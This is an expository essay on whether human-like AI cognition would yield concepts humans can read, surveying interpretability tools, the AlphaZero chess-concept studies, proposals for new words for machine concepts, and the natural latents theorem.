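# Whether human-like cognition would give AI concepts that humans can read

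## The argument and three senses of "readable"

Interpretability research tries to work out what an AI system is doing from the numbers inside it, not just from its answers. This is hard because developers train a large network on data instead of writing its inner workings by hand, so nobody has written down why it performs well. Some researchers think brain-like AI, which would learn and think by principles similar to the human brain's, would be easier to read. They argue that it would form the concepts that people form, so people could follow its thinking. Others answer that people cannot read their own brains, so resembling the brain would be little help.

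Suppose an AI that gives households financial advice has a concept of debt, and it has just advised a couple to sell their house. A concept here is a way of grouping things or situations that a system uses to predict and decide. The AI's concept of debt includes a mortgage, an overdrawn account and forty euros borrowed from a cousin, but not a birthday present. To read this concept, the couple might ask whether it is roughly the same as their own, which of the AI's billions of numbers represent it, or how it led to the advice. They probably want the answer to the last question most.

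The argument that human-like cognition would help them runs as follows:

1. An AI with human-like cognition will divide the world into human-like concepts.
2. People recognize human concepts.
3. So people can read what such an AI is thinking.

The opening premise is a claim about learning, and experiments can provide evidence about it. The claim that people recognize human concepts also needs checking, even though it sounds obvious, because recognition depends on the form in which a concept appears. People recognize debt in a contract or a conversation, but having the concept doesn't enable them to pick it out as a pattern of firing in a friend's cortex.

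### Shared, located, followed

A shared concept is a machine concept that groups things much as some human concept does. The couple could test for one without looking inside the AI, by asking it to classify a student loan, a gym membership with six months left, or a favor owed to a neighbor, and comparing its answers with their own.

A concept is located when an observer has found its internal encoding and labeled it correctly. People could agree with a machine on every case and still not know where in the machine the sorting happens, just as two accountants can share the concept of debt though neither can point to it in the other's head.

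Suppose researchers have located the pattern for debt and can see it become active while the AI works on the couple's case. Thousands of other patterns are active too, and each affects what comes after it. The researchers know that debt played some part, but not whether the system weighed the couple's debt against their income or used it as a sign that they would accept a low offer. To find out, they need a followed computation, meaning a chain of internal steps that people can trace well enough, and fast enough, to judge it. A trace that takes a team one month could help a later investigation, but it would come too late for a sale that closes on Friday.

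Researchers can also locate a concept that humans don't share. The AI might group households that tend to miss a payment soon after changing address. No human language has a word for that, but a patient researcher could find the pattern and describe it in a sentence. A system therefore doesn't strictly need human-like concepts to be readable. But such concepts would be easier to guess, because the researcher would already have the right labels and would only have to match them to patterns.

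### What there is to read

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes a number on. Training adjusts these weights, which are the network's parameters. The network's activations are the numbers its neurons pass on for a particular input. A representation is any internal pattern of neurons, activations or parameters that a system uses to encode something.

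The world model is the part of a system that stores what it has learned about how the world works, such as that lenders charge interest or that people who lose their jobs fall behind on rent. In a deep network this knowledge is spread across the parameters, and in a person much of it is stored in the synapses of the cortex. Neither parameters nor synapses are labeled with what they represent.

Researchers usually look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in that space. If one direction corresponds to debt, then the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the network represents debt. If every feature had its own neuron, people could read a network by checking the value of each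 neuron. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one recognizable thing, but many neurons are not monosemantic.

The main suspected cause is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, so that one neuron takes part in several. For example, a network with two neurons could represent debt as the direction (1, 0), rain as (−0.5, 0.87) and music as (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Each feature is read by measuring how far the activations reach in its direction and ignoring negative values. When only debt is present, debt reads 1 and the others read −0.5, so only debt registers. When debt and rain occur together, each reads 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. When all three occur at once, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and none of the features can be read. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are present at a time,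 and large networks have room for vastly more directions that barely interfere with one another. But it makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron in this example takes part in representing debt, rain and music, so examining it alone would not suggest any one concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Given a list of activations x, it computes a much longer list of candidate features, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from them as x̂ = Vf + c. In the standard version, training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this quantity small:

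|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction, the other term penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. With luck, one feature in the list responds to debt and little else. Somebody still has to label that feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and the label can be wrong. Even a good dictionary of features mainly helps locate concepts, and does not by itself show the steps from debt to selling the house.

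### Human-like in what respect?

"Thinks like a human" can refer to several properties, and the argument has a different strength for each.

Brain-like architecture copies the layout of the brain, such as the arrangement of the cortex. On its own, it guarantees very little about which concepts a system will have, since a newborn has this architecture but no concept of debt.

Brain-like learning, which copies the way the brain changes with experience, is a better candidate, but the concepts it produces depend on that experience. A brain-like learner that had only ever seen protein structures would have no use for the concept of debt either. To get from similar learning to shared concepts, the argument also requires either similar experience or natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that very different learners can be expected to arrive at. Relying on natural abstractions weakens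 the case for brain-like AI, because the more widely they hold, the more likely other designs are to find the same concepts without copying the brain.

Human-like behavior is weaker evidence of human-like cognition than it looks, because a system could answer every question about loans as a bank clerk would and reach the answers by a quite different route. Training on human text gives a model a different kind of likeness to people. Text records which things people group together and which they distinguish, so training a model to predict it strongly favors learning those groupings. Large language models have this likeness but share little of the brain's architecture or way of learning. If this likeness were sufficient for shared concepts, the case for building brain-like AI would have to rest on location or on following, where the resemblance has less to offer.

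### The roadmap and cognitive emulation

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), gives the neuroscientists' version of the argument. They reason that evolution shaped human brains so that people can learn from one another and live in societies. Studying how the brain does this might let engineers build systems with "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". This is a claim about getting along with a system, as people do with colleagues whose brains they have never seen, rather than about reading it.

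The details of the roadmap support this. It sorts seven research proposals by the safety problem each might help with: robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people mean) and assurance (checking that it works as intended), with a further label for attempts to simulate a human mind. Understanding a system's internal workings belongs under assurance, but the proposal to bring machine representations closer to human ones by training on brain data is listed under specification and robustness. Two other proposals, better cognitive architectures and interpretability methods borrowed from neuroscience, have assurance as their stated purpose. Similarly, Mineault and colleagues want to build "digital twins" of sensory systems, which are models that reproduce how the brain processes sights or sounds. They would then reverse engineer those models, which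 implies that even a network that closely copies the brain would still need to be interpreted.

They are also wary of copying people wholesale, given our record of war and prejudice, and recommend reproducing only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to model other minds. This is sensible, but it weakens the familiarity argument, because nobody has experience dealing with an intelligence that has human perception and social insight but lacks other human traits.

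The roadmap described many of its own proposals as embryonic. One of its authors took the case to a wider audience in a column for The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, which says neuroscientists have a head start of several decades in making sense of tangled networks. The column also concedes that many of the aspects of cognition most relevant to safety are "poorly characterized", and it calls for more neuroscience, with better recording tools and larger datasets. The program therefore depends on future knowledge of the brain, and it would be unfair to judge it as a finished method.

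Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in London in 2022, made the bolder claim that it could build systems that would be readable from the start. Before this change of course, it had worked on reading networks after training, including with sparse autoencoders, according to an outside review, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. Conjecture's February 2023 proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, called for AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company wanted to reproduce thought processes rather than simulate neurons, using any mixture of neural networks and ordinary code that worked, provided nothing unaccounted for went on in the background. It called any computation that works without people understanding why "Magic", and proposed to use as little as possible and to record where it was.

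Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) told users more directly that the systems would show how they work "in language you can read and follow". It also described the logic of large language models as entirely different from human thinking, so in the company's view, training on human text did not make a model human-like in the relevant sense.

Of the three conditions, this proposal is designed to meet "following". The household adviser would list the debts, compare the repayments with income, consider cheaper remedies and only then recommend a sale, and the couple could check each step. The reasoning is readable because engineers laid out the steps. Its human-likeness matters because people can check the kind of steps they might have taken themselves. Conjecture acknowledged that a human mind is not inherently easier to read. It counted much of human intuition as Magic,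 and it described emulated brains (detailed computer copies of particular people) as "big black boxes of weird computation". It noted that people who regard such copies as a safe route to advanced AI do so because they trust the process that produces them. A perfect copy of an accountant would have all of the accountant's concepts, but that would not enable its owner to locate any of them.

The difficulty comes when a step depends on intuition. Judging whether a borrower is honest does not break down neatly into smaller checks, because people can report only some of their own thinking, and a designer who cannot write the step out has to hand it to a black box. Conjecture was doing roughly that by 2024. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) announced that the company was "all in" on the approach and described hybrids in which language models and software carry out simple building blocks that engineers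 then combine. People can read how the blocks in such a system connect, but a block run by a language model may be as obscure inside as any other language model.

Ten months later, cognitive emulation had become a more distant goal. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) placed it last of five phases, after a programming language for AI workflows and methods for scaling them up, and introduced it as speculation. Their discussion of Voyager shows why they expected difficulties before that phase. In Voyager, GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing small programs that can call earlier ones. Each program is ordinary code with an English name. One run began with sensible programs such as "craftChest" and later added "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour treat keeping such a library coherent as the key problem of their third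 phase. The library gets harder to follow as it grows, even though every program in it has a name in human terms. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down.

### An opaque container with alien contents

The best-known denial that people can read AI systems is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking because its matrices are opaque. He added that what is inside them is very likely alien too, so it would not translate well into human thoughts even if someone could see it.

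The container is opaque if researchers can't locate the AI's concepts, and the contents are alien if humans don't share those concepts. Brain-like AI is meant to address alienness. Even if it succeeded completely and the household adviser had exactly the couple's concept of debt, the container would be as opaque as before. Steven Byrnes argues that a cortex-like world model is opaque, which raises this problem for brain-like AI in particular. Solving opacity alone wouldn't be enough either, because a researcher with a perfect view of alien concepts would see patterns but have no words for them.

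Even if both parts failed, the couple might still not understand the advice. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that whether a representation is interpretable depends on who is reading it. The word "intraepithelial" explains a diagnosis to a doctor but means nothing to the patient. They therefore define the task as learning representations that let a machine communicate with a specific person, and ask how well the machine's concepts align with that person's.

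Part of their test is disentanglement. Each variable in the machine's representation should depend on at most one underlying factor, so it shouldn't change when only other factors do. If the debt variable changes when the couple's ages change but their debts don't, information about age has leaked into it, and the name "debt" is misleading. Marconato and colleagues show that such leakage amounts to a lack of disentanglement and hence of alignment. They also hold that disentanglement is not enough for interpretability, since the couple could learn nothing from a variable that tracked only debt but on a scrambled scale.

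Familiar names can also be misunderstood, because the people who label the training data may attach a different meaning to a word than the person reading the explanation. For example, an accountant's "liabilities" include money that customers have paid in advance for goods not yet delivered, which few households would think of as debt. The paper's definition leaves open whether perfect alignment would be sufficient for interpretability. This is reasonable because alignment is a relation between two vocabularies, and knowing the words in an explanation may not be enough to understand it. A couple could know every word in a calculation of forty thousand steps and still have no idea why they should sell their house.

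## A forecast about human-level concepts, tested on chess

Other designs might arrive at human concepts without copying the brain, and one forecast is that this will happen at around human-level performance. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in a comment.

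### Readability that rises, then falls

The forecast is a curve showing how readable models are as they get stronger. It starts high because very simple models are easy to read. For example, a linear regression that predicts house prices might have one coefficient for floor area and another for distance from the station, and anyone can see what each does. The curve then drops sharply, because somewhat stronger models rely on confused concepts that don't quite match anything in the world. It climbs again as models approach human performance and their concepts become crisp and recognizable. Past that point it falls, because the models' concepts are still as crisp but become alien to people.

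Olah attributes the dip to middling models lacking the capacity to express the full concepts they need. A weak image classifier, for example, might not have room for a full concept of a wheel and might instead detect a dark ring near the ground, which would match most cars but also a few manhole covers. Olah compared two networks that classify photographs and found InceptionV1, from 2014, easier to interpret than the less accurate AlexNet, from 2012. Capacity can't simply mean size here, since InceptionV1 has about a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. Two networks are also weak evidence for a whole curve, and researchers have since measured readability across many more vision models.

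Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, made a similar guess in an interview before he knew of Olah's view. He expected AI systems to become more interpretable as they started using human concepts. He thought sufficiently intelligent systems would eventually find better, alien concepts, but that systems "10x more intelligent than us" would probably still use ones that humans could understand. Shah therefore placed the downturn later than Olah did, though they may disagree less than it seems, because humans might be able to understand a concept that no human already has. Hubinger suspected that the downturn depends on who is reading, and that people with AI assistance might be able to understand the concepts for longer.

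Even if the forecast is right, it mostly concerns whether AI and humans would share concepts, rather than how to locate those concepts in the AI. Daniel Filan made this objection, using the human brain as his example, when he reviewed the post about a year later in the same comment thread.

### Going around human concepts

Donald Hobson objected that Shah's reasoning works only if abstractions lie along a single line, from crude to human to superhuman, so that an improving system has to pass through the human ones. Hobson thought that abstractions differ in many dimensions, so a system could bypass the human ones. As it passed human-level performance, it would need concepts about as useful for prediction as human ones, but they could be quite different. People might not notice that they lacked these concepts, just as they lacked the concept of entropy for most of history although it would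 have been useful.

Hobson exempted systems designed from a detailed neurological model of humans. He thought that any AI people could understand through ordinary empathy would be more or less an uploaded human mind, and that people would have to study any other AI by abstract reasoning, as they study mathematics.

Advocates of brain-like AI therefore have some reason to hope that Hobson is right, since copying the brain may then be the only way to get human concepts. But the exemption covers only a detailed neurological model, which is much more than a learning rule borrowed from the cortex, and nobody has one yet.

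Others replied to Hobson that the world itself makes a concept like "tree" hard to miss, which is the idea behind natural abstractions. Hobson then suggested comparing networks with small children to tell the two views apart. If networks have strange concepts only because they lack data or some other resource, small children should have similarly strange ones. If instead the networks' concepts differ from children's without being uniformly better or worse, the same level of ability probably allows more than one set of concepts. He added that a system's concepts could be a third subhuman, a third human and a third superhuman, and people would still find the system hard to understand.

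Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, combines Hobson's premise with something like Olah's turning point. He describes human intelligence as a point, or at best a small region, in a many-dimensional space of capabilities. He thinks resemblance to human representations is a useful sign of competence up to human level, but that requiring it beyond that level would limit what a system can do. His main example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a winning move that a human had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of playing. But an unexpected move is poor evidence of an unfamiliar concept, because a program can find such a move by applying familiar ideas and calculating further ahead than people do. Determining which of these produced the move requires examining the program's internal workings.

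### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, is a good test case because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure uses those outputs to explore possible continuations, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favors and how the game ends. The network begins with random parameters and, combined with the search, ends up far better than any human player. It therefore passes through the range of ability about which Olah and Hobson disagree, without human labels or text that could push it towards human concepts.

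McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to any position. The function for "has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and the function for mobility gives a score for how freely the pieces can move. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation formula contains a good deal of human chess knowledge, and wrote 116 more themselves.

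For each concept they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to predict the concept from the network's activations:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations at one layer. Training chose the weights w and the constant b so that g(z) came close to c on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The researchers then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

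r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The probes have to be this simple because a more powerful one could work out king safety from the positions of the pieces by itself, and its success would not be evidence about AlphaZero. As a check, the researchers also trained probes on the board position alone and on the untrained network. They repeated this for every layer and for many versions of the network saved during training to see where and when each concept appeared.

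The probes detected many human concepts, including whether the player was in check, whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. According to an earlier, longer version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the score for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position passed 0.75 after ten of the network's 20 main layers, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. For many concepts, the probes did badly until around step 32,000 and then improved quickly.

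McGrath and colleagues also ran the analysis in reverse, trying to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from the human concepts. Material, meaning the total value of each side's pieces, mattered almost from the start. King safety, mobility and threats became important only from about step 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces settled close to those in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, studied games between saved versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results and described much the same order. The version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 of their games, and it seemed to him to have a solid grasp of material. He found later versions better at judging attacks on the king.

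AlphaZero could have developed other concepts in place of these but did not, which counts against Hobson's claim that its concepts would be nothing like ours. The agreement on check and material is less impressive than it sounds, because any strong player has to keep track of check, which is part of the rules, and a player who ignored material would lose. King safety and mobility are better evidence, because people worked those out over centuries of play. The test positions came from human games, so the agreement may be weaker in the kinds of position that only AlphaZero reaches.

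AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also developed differently from that of humans. Before 1800, human players nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and they only gradually accepted other first moves. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 legal first moves alike and then narrowed them down. The entropy of first moves, which is higher when choices are more evenly spread, rose from 0.33 to 1.87 bits for humans and fell from 4.32 to 2.86 bits for AlphaZero. Separate training runs of AlphaZero also differed from one another. In one well-known opening, one run assigned a 92.8% probability to a reply that another run assigned 5.5%, and many experts consider that reply and its main rival equally good. So learners can share many concepts and still make different choices.

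### Where the match breaks down

One result resembles Olah's curve on a small scale. As AlphaZero got stronger, Stockfish's score for threats could be predicted from its activations more accurately at first, and later less accurately. This doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaZero reached a human concept and then left it behind. The 2021 version gives more ordinary explanations for low or falling scores. The network may have used the information in an early layer and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. It may also compute the same threats as Stockfish but weight them differently, in which case the two would still share the concept.

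Some of the probes' mistakes followed a pattern. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In 12 of them the probe was too favorable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. This is probably because Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for the capture, since a separate part of the program looks ahead through exchanges, while AlphaZero's network has to do some of the looking ahead itself. The two "scores" agree on most positions but differ on a recognizable kind of position because they do different jobs in the two programs.

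The probes could not detect some other concepts at all. Many of these involved pawns, perhaps because the penalty on weights makes it harder to detect a concept spread over many squares. Even a successful probe shows only that information about a concept is present, not that the network uses it, and the probe may have found something that accompanies the concept instead. The scores typically stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers must be doing something that the list of human concepts doesn't cover. When the researchers broke the activations in those layers into components without using human labels, they could not explain most of the components.

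### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

In his review of Hubinger's post, Filan wrote that strong Go programs had changed how people play, but that as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

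The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero learned whatever explains such a disagreement late, so it is likely to be difficult. In each position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that some concept explains this preference and corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, z. They looked for a list of numbers v such that v·z is higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison. Many lists can meet these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

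This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers first checked whether each could be taught to another network. The student was the latest version from AlphaZero's training that chose the same move as the finished system in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability check removed 97.6% of the candidates.

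To test for novelty, they collected the activations that AlphaZero's network produces for 17,184 positions from its own games and for the same number from human games. They extracted a set of basic directions from each collection, then tried to rebuild each candidate by combining a limited number of directions from one set. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better than the human ones at every number allowed. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates passed both filters. A concept that passes is "novel" only in the sense that it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Some human player could still know the idea well.

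The pupils were four of the best players in the world. The 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

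| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right given four participants and about a hundred answers. They acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The experiment with student networks used training on random positions to control for general improvement, but the experiment with grandmasters had no equivalent. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped. At least one of the grandmasters, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's play because he had analyzed it for the earlier study.

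One concept, on which a grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the cover around Black's king, and in one line this allows White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was. Grandmasters already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so any novelty lay in the combination and in when to use it.

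The preprint also describes a failure with a concept that involved playing for space instead of winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but rejected its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give priority to other things, such as getting the king to safety early. They attribute some of the differences to the conditions people play under. Human players get tired, run short of time and hope that their opponents will make mistakes, so they often simplify a winning position. AlphaZero's training did not reward it for winning quickly. If Schut and colleagues are right, even a program that learns in a thoroughly brain-like way might develop some of the same unfamiliar concepts under AlphaZero's training conditions.

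The study also separates teaching a concept from labeling it. The researchers had each concept as a list of numbers and could produce examples of it on demand, but they struggled to put any of them into words. They described one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warned that such labels oversimplify. Locating a concept requires both its encoding and a correct label, and they had only the encoding. The grandmasters didn't follow the network's computation, and neither did anyone else. They saw a line of moves and judged it with their own understanding of chess, much as they would judge a colleague's analysis. This is useful, but it doesn't explain how the network came to prefer the line.

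When someone asked Olah in 2019 where a close relative of AlphaZero would fall on his curve, he guessed that it had abstractions human players lacked, and hoped that people could still understand them with effort. He expected the effort to grow as models moved further down the slope. The results with the grandmasters fit that guess fairly well. But AlphaZero contains human concepts, unfamiliar ones that experts can partly learn, and a good deal that nobody has identified, so Hobson's mixture describes it better than a single point on a curve. AlphaZero evidently didn't need human-like cognition to form the human concepts, and experts could learn some of the unfamiliar ones even though it lacked such cognition. The teaching did rely on world-class pupils and on a game in which anyone can check a move with a computer, and a couple deciding whether to sell their house would have neither advantage.

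### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues avoided the problem of language by using puzzles. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words instead. Been Kim also worked on both AlphaZero studies. The 2025 paper starts from the premise that machines and people conceptualize the world differently, even where they seem to agree, and it treats interpretability as a communication problem. Chess players have words like "fork" and "pin" so they don't have to explain each idea from scratch every time. People who want to discuss what AlphaZero does will need similar words for its concepts.

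A new word would also guard against assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The same caution would apply to the probe for Stockfish's score, which matched the score well except when a queen was about to be captured.

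A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues want words between those extremes, for concepts just beyond what the learner already knows. Schut's team worked with chess champions because a word that helps a grandmaster may do nothing for a club player.

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They grant that it may have seemed to narrow as machines approached human level, but they expect superhuman machines to widen it, the same pattern as in Olah's curve. One of their reasons is that, by definition, people don't know how to do what they can't do. This reason is weak, because a machine can outperform people through speed alone while using concepts they know well. Their better evidence is that changing one meaningless word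 in a prompt can drastically alter a language model's answer, and nobody can yet reason about why. This strangeness doesn't depend on superhuman ability. Another objection is that a long description in ordinary language would serve as well as a new word. They reply that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to describe one every time, and could not build words like "houseboat" at all.

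Their demonstration used a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They added new words to the model's vocabulary and trained only the embeddings of those words, using examples of preferred and less preferred responses. One new word stood for a human notion of response length and another for diversity, and putting them in a prompt changed the model's answers to match. These two words teach the model human concepts, but someone trying to read a model needs to learn the model's concepts. A third word stands for one of those, what the model itself counts as a good response, and users can put it in a prompt and see what kind of answer comes back. Hewitt and colleagues stress that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and a person who meets the third word still has to learn its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did.

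## When two minds must share a concept

Some people who answered Hobson thought the world itself makes a concept like "tree" hard to miss. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, based a research program on the same intuition and described it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). One of his examples is a gear. It contains a vast number of atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation.

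The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a short summary of most physical systems contains everything about them that matters far away, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth expects short summaries mainly because of chaos. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions soon grow until nobody can predict where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed, so only those facts are worth keeping.

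Wentworth thought that establishing the claim about different minds would ideally involve proving theorems, and four years later he and David Lorell published one.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who both predict the same data, which has two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the data with a latent variable, a quantity it never observes directly but uses to account for what it does observe. Alice wants to know whether her variable corresponds to anything in Bob's model, which she can't see.

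The answer depends on two conditions. The first is mediation, which requires the two parts to be independent given the latent variable Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. The second condition is redundancy. It must be possible to recover Λ even when one part is missing, so with two parts, each must be enough by itself:

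Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

An approximate version requires H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) to be small, where H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is temperature. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can find it by measuring either one. Once you know the temperature, knowing how the molecules in one chunk move doesn't help you predict how those in the other move.

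The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the data, that they divide the data into the same two parts, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half has a short proof. Alice can compute her latent from X₁ or from X₂, and the two answers always agree. Given Bob's latent, however, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers must be independent as well. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. Once Bob's latent has a value, therefore, Alice's can have only one value. In symbols, with I for the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another:

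H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) = 0

For the "only if" half, suppose that Bob just memorizes X₁. His memory is a latent that satisfies mediation, since hearing X₁ again would tell him nothing new about X₂. Alice's guarantee must hold for this Bob, so her latent must be recoverable from X₁ alone. It must also hold for a Bob who memorizes X₂, so her latent must be recoverable from X₂ alone as well. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

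The proof does not depend on how Alice and Bob learn or what they are made of, so Alice could be a person and Bob a deep network that does not resemble a brain.

### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, but neither agent knows this. They see 1,000 flips and treat the first 500 as X₁ and the last 500 as X₂. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because someone who knows it can't improve a forecast of the second batch by studying the first.

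The bias satisfies redundancy approximately. The share of heads in 500 flips has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02, so the estimate from either batch falls within 0.02 of the true bias about two times in three. No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly. The batches therefore share only a rounded value of the bias, and given that value alone, they are not quite independent. The theorem allows for such errors, but its guarantee weakens as they grow.

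Dividing the flips into two batches matters. If each of the 1,000 flips were a separate part, leaving one out would hardly change the estimate, but a single flip would give very little information about the bias.

Other variables fail one of the conditions. The side that came up more often satisfies redundancy, because either batch will almost certainly give "heads". But it fails mediation, because knowing that the flips were mostly heads doesn't make the first batch useless for predicting the second. If the first batch has 350 heads, we should still expect about 350 in the second, and if it has 480, about 480. The exact sequence of the first 500 flips satisfies mediation for the same reason that Bob's memory did, but it fails redundancy because nobody could recover it from the second batch.

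Wentworth and Lorell calculate how well the bias determines the median when each batch has 1,000 flips and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin.

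### Knowing that a translation exists

The theorem guarantees that some function turns Bob's latent into Alice's, but it doesn't specify the function. If Bob stored the bias of the coin in encrypted form, the theorem would still hold, because the encrypted number still determines the bias. In a deep network, the function might take millions of activations as its input, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that matching words to natural latents remains "hard work" for the agents. So even when the theorem guarantees a shared concept, researchers still face the problem Steven Byrnes raises of locating it among unlabeled parameters.

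Agreement about the data is also a strong assumption. If the household adviser forecasts missed payments much better than the couple can, they don't assign the same probabilities, and the theorem doesn't cover the concepts behind those forecasts. The agents may disagree about other matters, so a superhuman system and a physicist could still be sure of sharing the concept of temperature. But the guarantee doesn't apply where a machine has surpassed people, which is also where Olah expected its concepts to become alien.

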